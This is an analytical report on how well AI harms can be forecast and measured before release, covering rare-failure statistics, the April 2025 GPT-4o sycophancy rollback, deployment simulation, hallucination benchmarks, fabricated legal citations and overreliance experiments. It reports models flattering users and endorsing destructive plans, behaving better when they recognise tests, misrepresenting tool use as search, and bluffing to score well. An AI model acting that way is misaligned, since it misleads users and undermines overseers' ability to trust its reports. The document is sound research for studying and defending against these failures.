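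Longer-range forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a math problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

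Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's choice of forecasts affects these comparisons, but nearly all the errors about AI ability were underestimates.

Todd attributes part of his error to misreading benchmark scores. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% looks negligible but can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Some of the jumps that surprised people in 2022 may therefore have been less sudden than they appeared. A forecaster who watches the small early gains has a better chance of predicting the large ones.

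Forecasts about society have a more mixed record. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though it is easier to be right when predicting little change than when predicting a particular change. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks, and it didn't. One essay is thin evidence, but *AI 2027* shows a similar pattern. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its forecast that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026 was wrong.

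Better forecasters may not be enough to close the gap. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists *conditional* forecasts among the remaining challenges. Predicting the effects of a release requires a conditional forecast, such as how many more people will take the wrong dose of a medicine if the company releases the model than if it does not. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

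### What a clean test proves

Even a company that knows which failure to look for has to find it in a sample. Suppose testers put 10,000 questions about medicines to a chatbot and every answer is safe. If each answer has the same probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives an upper limit of

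*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. To lower that ceiling to 300, the company would need 10 million clean tests.

The rule gives only an upper limit, so the true number may be zero. That limit is reliable only if the test questions resemble real ones and the testers recognise every failure. Ten thousand well-formed English questions, for example, show little about how the chatbot will answer a parent who types half a sentence in Estonian.

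*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this kind of calculation with measured failure rates. The study sampled 9,000 answers to 90 prompts from each model, then multiplied the failure rate by an expected number of queries, which is the *N* × *p* part of the formula for total harm. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. The size of the difference also depended on what counted as a failure, such as whether gibberish was included, so someone has to define failure before the result can be interpreted.

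### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a model is to answer a dangerous request. The model may refuse on every attempt in a test and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance, which they call the *elicitation probability*, for each test query. They then use the highest probabilities in the test to predict how high the highest will be when people send many more queries.

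The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the most dangerous queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in a thousand 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for ten thousand and 1.8 for a hundred thousand. The worst query in a hundred thousand would then have an elicitation probability of about one in 60, compared with one in a million for the worst in a hundred.

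Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Underestimates are a particular concern because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

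The researchers also looked at the chance that at least one of many queries succeeds. This chance can be high even when each query nearly always fails, so an attacker who sends enough queries does not need a clever prompt.

The researchers' largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would require running billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers adapt to the model, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

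Work in 2026 has tried to measure rare failures with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make a deliberately unsafe version of a model that often produces harmful answers. The researchers then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 answers would show no failures about 95% of the time. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to become harmful, without using a second model.

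*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that existing methods are still fragile for the rarest failures. Some estimate the probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety test. All these methods also require someone to decide first which behaviour to count.

### The flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

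The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

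Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product.

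The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

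The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

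By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The behaviour was common, so the 3/*n* rule does not explain this failure. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but the launch tests covered neither. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

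OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to offer some new versions to volunteers first, and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, a change the company had misjudged.

Two days of real use revealed what the tests had missed, which supports the case for monitoring. But flattery is easy to notice, and annoyed users complained in public. If the update had instead made people slightly worse at deciding whether to see a doctor, the problem might have gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI's account does not include the number of people who acted on the model's bad advice.

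### Replaying old conversations

A year later OpenAI published a method that might have helped. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. Automated graders count how often the new replies contain each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

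The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about using a tool. They finalised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had adjusted the method once after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

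OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across all the models was off by a factor of 1.5. It also compares the method, which replays conversations, with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had previously caused trouble. Where the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests did so in 7.

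Replaying conversations did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was often close. A regulator would mainly want to know about large changes, and replaying conversations was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

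The researchers badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and only a small part to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

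That is encouraging, but each new model in the study was a modest upgrade for people who were already using ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Old conversations cannot show how people will use a feature that did not exist at the time.

Models can often recognise a test and may behave better when they do. Replaying real conversations also reduces this problem. When the researchers asked a model to pick out the tests, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests, but only 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

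The method does not work for rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure just below that rate could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products, such as a recruitment tool built on the model.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat the exercise, because OpenAI and its competitors usually cannot share private conversations. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions from the public data were still right about which of two models was better behaved 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

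Replaying conversations might well have exposed the sycophancy of April 2025, since it appeared in ordinary chats, provided that a grader or auditor recognised it as a problem. It would not have shown what people did after the chats ended. The study forecasts how often a model misbehaves but does not estimate how many people are harmed as a result.

### A duty to forecast

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest capability tier any of their models has reached so far. Measure 1.1, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires this estimate for every risk for which a company has defined such tiers. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and joint forecasts produced with other providers.

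A company that expects its models to reach the next tier of cyber offence in eight months can start building the safeguards now. If the models get there sooner than expected, the safeguards may not be ready. Todd's results suggest that predicting too late a date is the more likely mistake. Joint forecasts would not necessarily correct it, because averaging several estimates cancels errors in different directions but not an error that all the forecasters share.

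Measure 1.1 does not require companies to report later how accurate their estimates were, so neither they nor the AI Office would automatically learn from any errors. The experts who chaired the drafting also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and recommended a foresight unit.

The forecasting duty concerns what models will be able to do, and it covers only risks with tiers. A company has to forecast when a model might help somebody manipulate voters on a large scale, but not how many patients will rely on a chatbot's advice. The Code's introductory text does give some attention to use, saying that companies should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks.

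### From a wrong answer to an injury

Predicting harm from an AI model's behaviour requires working out the steps in between. Nuclear engineers have done a similar analysis for reactors since the 1970s, using *event trees*. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches on whether each safety system works or fails. The engineers give every branch a probability and multiply along each path to estimate how often the reactor core will be damaged.

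The same arithmetic works for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, but the inputs are much less certain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tests find one dangerous answer in every 1,000, and that people ask 10 million such questions, which makes 10,000 dangerous answers. Perhaps 5% to 50% of the people who receive one act on it, and between one in 1,000 and one in 10 of those become ill. The estimate then ranges from 0.5 to 500 cases of illness. Better testing of the model would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how many people act on a dangerous answer and how many of them become ill.

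The Code requires companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that the Code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on any. Classical methods assume that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. This is reasonable for a reactor, but much less so for a language model, which works in open-ended settings, reaches its answers in ways nobody can easily inspect, and can be wrong without any outward sign.

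There are two leading proposals for predicting societal risks before release. One describes particular scenarios and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. The other uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A network can capture connections between events that simply multiplying their probabilities would miss. For instance, people who ask about an unusual medicine may be more likely to get a wrong answer and less able to spot it. Analysts can revise the network when test results or incident reports arrive. But large networks are difficult to compute, and experts find it hard to supply reliable probabilities for them.

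Jackson and colleagues deal only with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. They leave out bias and job losses, although they think some of the same questions arise there. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and finds that most organisations do not take the earlier step of systematically listing the ways people might misuse their systems.

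A rough model can still be useful if its makers write down their assumptions. In the medicines example, it would give a regulator reason to fund a study of what patients do with the chatbot's answers before funding more tests of the chatbot. It would not justify a precise prediction, such as that a release will injure 50 people.

### What would settle the question

A public record of forecasts and results would do more to answer this question than further argument. Before each release, a provider could give an outside body its predictions and the exact method for measuring the results, and that body could score the predictions after six months. The predictions would have to cover effects on people as well as the model's replies, such as how many users act on a wrong answer without checking it, or how many voters are misled about the registration deadline. They would also have to be more accurate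 than assuming that nothing will change. OpenAI's forecasts have met that standard only for the model's own behaviour, and only where rates changed substantially.

The record should include every serious harm discovered after a release, and the outside body could note whether the provider had listed it, tested for it and estimated its frequency. The sycophantic update would count as a risk that staff had discussed but nobody had tested for. If most unexpected harms were like this, the remedy would be better testing before release, but if most were harms that nobody had thought of, the argument for monitoring would be much stronger.

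Staggered releases would help with conditional forecasts. If a company gave a new version to a random tenth of its users first, it could compare them with the other nine tenths to see what difference the new version made. This would work for harms that affect people one at a time, such as wrong doses or emotional dependence, but it would work poorly for an election, because the result also affects voters who never use the chatbot.

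None of this would settle the dispute over the most severe risks, because there is no series of past cases to score forecasts against. The available evidence is indirect: whether near misses in tests predict failures in larger tests, whether a model helps novices in controlled trials, and whether models reach capability tiers when their developers said they would. Reasonable people could accept all of this evidence and still disagree about whether to release a model.

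## How often models state falsehoods, and whether tests show it

In September 2026, two published "hallucination rates" for the same OpenAI model were 4.2% and 51%, and both may have been correct. They differed this much even though testers have measured factual error many times, and it should be the easiest societal risk to measure before release, because a question about a date or a dose usually has a right answer.

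### Why models guess

Errors in training text are one reason language models state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that a model would make factual errors even if its training text were perfectly accurate.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows a pattern, but birthdays do not. The model can still produce a plausible date for someone whose birthday appeared in that text only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. The researchers asked an openly available model for the birthday of Kalai, who is one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in autumn.

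Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone could use a language model for this second task by checking whether it gives the statement a high enough probability. If the model often misjudges statements, it must also often write false ones. Leaving aside some correction terms that are usually small,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

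The researchers also derive a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model's error rate on these facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) published an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

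The minimum applies to the model after the first stage. Falsehoods are not inevitable in a finished product, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never invent anything. In the second stage, developers try to make the model more useful and more truthful, but it still guesses. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under those rules, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point, on average, by guessing. Developers who tune their models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess instead of admitting ignorance.

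Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and guessing pays only when the model is at least 90% sure. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because one more specialised test of truthfulness would not outweigh all the tests that reward bluffing. This is an argument from incentives. It shows that guessing pays under the usual scoring, but not how much less models would guess if the scoring changed.

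### One model, several error rates

The testing firm Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question falsely than correctly. It also publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model. Among the questions the model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of saying that it does not know.

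At maximum effort, the rate is 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its sister model Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A reader could easily take the 59% to mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong more often than it is right. But the rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right and *g* the share of the rest on which it guesses wrongly, its wrong answers make up

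(1 − *a*) × *g*

of all questions. A model that is right on 60% and guesses on half of the rest is wrong on 20%. It answers 80% of the questions, so a quarter of its answers are false. The figures 50%, 25% and 20% all describe the same performance. The table compares this model with a more cautious one that knows less. (Both are invented.)

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 40% |
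| Wrong guesses among the remaining questions | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 20% | 6% |
| Wrong answers among the answers it gives | 25% | 13% |
| Score per 100 questions if a mistake costs 1 point | 40 | 34 |
| Score per 100 questions if a mistake costs 9 points | −120 | −14 |

A model that guesses when unsure is better for a pub quiz than one that declines to answer, but much worse for questions about drug doses. Benchmark designers have to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers without knowing how the model will be used.

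A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows anything, since a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Despite its guessing, GPT-6.2 Astra answers more of the questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The 4.2% and the 51% both refer to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The 4.2% comes from OpenAI's internal test, and the 51% comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, and then 4.2% again. OpenAI said the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of the available model's performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy,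 told Forlini that the model's technical documentation gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. The two rates may differ only because the tests used different questions and denominators, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

GPT-6 Astra guessed less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both tests. The rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% on OpenAI's test and from 92% to 51% on AA-Omniscience. A test that is hard to interpret on its own can therefore still show a trend if its designers keep the method fixed. On AA-Omniscience, the rate rose again to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the more capable successor.

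### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on a single try, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it is right every time. Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, and the researchers used the results to calculate the chance that a model would get all four variants right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

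The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of a perfect run averaged 86%. Small differences between models on single tries became much larger on perfect runs. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both, although it guesses more than the Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on whether a customer is more concerned about careless mistakes or guessing.

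GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got 16 in a row right 92% of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, the second figure would be only about 70%, because 0.978^16 ≈ 0.70. Its mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

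The difference matters for errors that add up, such as the false registration deadline. A voter who asks a chatbot twice may notice a contradiction if it gets the date wrong only now and then, but if it is wrong every time, the second answer will seem to confirm the first. A chatbot with an average accuracy of 98% over many questions could do either.

These percentages are a weak measure of factual knowledge. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the error rates should be higher than in everyday use. People also made mistakes, with individual volunteers answering 91% of the sampled questions correctly.

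Kelly and colleagues also measured how often models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on questions they got wrong: 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They did not count how often the same models hedged when they were right. If a model hedges just as often on correct answers, its hedging doesn't help users spot mistakes.

### Answers about the news

Benchmark questions have short, fixed answers, but people often ask models to explain recent events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages.

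In their full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers they reviewed. News coverage often misreported this as the share of answers that were false. The most common problem was sourcing, in 31% of answers. An answer with the right facts can fail on sourcing if it credits them to a broadcaster that never reported them. The figure closest to a rate of factual error is 20%, the share of answers with major inaccuracies such as invented details or outdated information, according to The Sofia Globe. ASIS, an association of security professionals, puts the share with any problem, including minor ones, at 81%.

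Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. A year later, Google's Gemini 4 models were among the least inclined to guess on AA-Omniscience. The two results don't conflict, because the later one came from newer models doing a different task, but ranking the companies by either result would have been misleading about the other.

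Broadcasters are well placed to judge whether an answer misrepresents their reporting, but they also compete with the assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. These interests may have affected which problems they called significant. They are less likely to explain why the share of answers with significant problems, among answers to questions about the BBC's own coverage, fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the later study.

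All four assistants have changed since then, so the percentages are evidence of how they performed in 2025. In its press release, EBU (2025) called independent and continuing monitoring essential and said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. Repeating it would be more useful than another single study, because the trend depends less than the other results on how strictly the journalists judged the answers.

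### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim by citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for the decisions, they supplied text that ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine that June.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions from around the world. It includes a case if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system invented, with a few exceptions for unconfirmed suspicions. The database held 206 cases in July 2025, when NPR (2025) reported on it, and 1,455 in May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

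A running total can only rise, so the quarterly figures for 2026 show the trend better. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there weren't that many cases, "all things considered". Lawyers' growing use of AI should have pushed the number up, which supports his explanation. The latest figures may still rise, because courts take time to rule on a filing and Charlotin adds cases as he finds them.

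Charlotin's database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Its coverage also depends on what courts publish, and is strongest in the United States, where court records are easiest to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) keeps a separate British count that combines suspected and confirmed cases, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

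More important, the database mainly records the mistakes that are easiest to catch, such as invented cases, which anyone can detect by looking up the citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. But a model may also cite a real case for a point the court never made, or rely on a decision that a higher court has set aside, and somebody has to read the case to catch these errors. As more lawyers use citation checkers, the number of invented cases may keep falling while subtler errors remain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites 2025 research in which specialised legal research products gave false information in 17% to 33% of tests, even though they look up documents before answering.

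The count also doesn't measure harm. Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026) that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. But their opponents have paid someone to search for decisions that don't exist, and a New York judge has warned that invented decisions can damage the reputations of the judges named on them.

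Courts are about the best place to detect such errors, because the other side has a financial reason to check every citation and the judge's ruling is often public. When someone at home asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, no opponent checks the answer and no official records the outcome. The lack of a list of 2,334 wrong answers about medicines is therefore not evidence that chatbots are more accurate about medicine than about law.

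### An error that belongs to no category

Factual error is a fairly predictable risk. Helberger and Diakopoulos identified it in February 2023, a New York court had dealt with a case of it by that June, and Kalai and Vempala had explained it mathematically by November. Researchers still had to measure how often models made errors in each task and find out whether people believed them.

A list of high-risk uses nevertheless handles false statements badly. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems intended to help judges research the law, but not chatbots that help lawyers or people representing themselves, who make up most of those in Charlotin's database. The same model can invent a court decision, a drug dose or a line of dialogue in a film review, and a list long enough to cover all three would bring back the problem of over-regulation.

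Defenders of lists reasonably answer that an error rate is most informative when the task is narrow. A firm that sells recruitment software can compare a few thousand of its summaries with the original CVs and report how often the software got a qualification wrong. A hospital would learn much more from that error rate than from a score on 6,000 general knowledge questions. The list helps by identifying the tasks for which somebody should measure an error rate, but everybody else's questions remain untested.

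A capability threshold would not fill the gap. Small models make mistakes too, and on AA-Omniscience OpenAI's leading models fell from 92% to 51%, then rose to 59%, while their capabilities kept improving.

Regular monitoring suits the problem better because it can cover a service whatever people use it for. But a general duty to monitor factual error would let OpenAI report 4.2% and leave out the 51%. An informative report would have to give right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, state how many questions the testers asked and in which languages, and show whether the model gave the same answer when they asked again. The method would have to stay the same from year to year. Someone outside the company should also keep some of the questions secret, because developers can train a model on any test they have seen. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of their 544 questions private for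 this reason.

Refusals matter as much as wrong answers in such a report. If a regulator limited only wrong answers, a company could comply by having its chatbot decline every question about medicines, including those it would have answered correctly.

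## How far people rely on wrong answers

A chatbot's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but most false answers do harm only when somebody believes them. In 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos therefore listed overreliance as a danger separate from factual error. Overreliance is harder to measure because researchers have to observe the user as well as the model.

### Accepted errors

Overreliance can be defined as the probability that a user accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and calls the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct answer, underreliance. To measure either, researchers usually ask people a question, show them the model's answer and ask again. They can count how many people switch to the model's answer. For numerical questions, they can calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves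 towards the model's answer as a fraction of the initial gap. Someone who guesses 100 kilometres, sees the model's answer of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half way, a weight of 0.5.

If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *r* the overreliance rate, the share of questions that end in an accepted error is

*e* × *r*.

A better model lowers *e*, but it may also give people less reason to check, which raises *r*. The numbers in this table are invented.

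| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 30% | 80% |
| Accepted errors among all questions | 3% | 3.2% |
| Accepted right answers among all questions, if users accept them equally often | 27% | 76.8% |

The developer has cut errors by more than half, yet users accept slightly more wrong answers than before. Any overreliance rate above 75% would cancel the improvement. People also tend to ask a better model more questions, which would further increase the number of wrong answers they accept. But users of the better model also accept almost three times as many right answers (last row). Whether they are better off depends on what they would otherwise have done.

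Overreliance is often confused with justified trust, loss of skill and emotional dependence. A doctor who accepts a laboratory result because the laboratory is nearly always right shows justified trust, even when that result is wrong. A programmer who can no longer find bugs unaided has lost a skill, which can happen even if the model never makes a mistake. Someone who feels distressed when a chatbot is unavailable may be emotionally dependent on it, whether or not its answers are true.

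### Experiments with wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that is repeatedly wrong. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. An earlier group had got only 47% of them right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

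When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded participants in the fifth conversation 95% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. When the researchers didn't reveal the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. These figures don't quite measure overreliance, because the chatbot was right in about half of the fifth conversations and the researchers had chosen questions that participants felt unsure about.

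A third experiment comes closer, because in the fifth conversation the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Gave up the right answer, with feedback | Gave up the right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

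The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Feedback protected people from the bad chatbot but left them more vulnerable to the good one's first mistake, so a better model could raise the overreliance rate. The chatbot's arguments also mattered, since 17% of other participants adopted the wrong answer when they saw only a one-line message naming it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

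In the last experiment, some participants had a human adviser, another member of the public who had the same instructions to persuade as the AI. On the final question, people accepted a false answer 63% of the time from the AI and 33% of the time from a person. They accepted a true answer 78% of the time from the AI and 65% of the time from a person. The AI was more persuasive whether the answer was true or false, though the comparison would probably be different with human experts.

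Real-world overreliance rates may well be lower than these. Jones and colleagues told the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, and the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students with little at stake. The researchers call the rates a high watermark because comparable studies usually shift participants' agreement by about ten percentage points.

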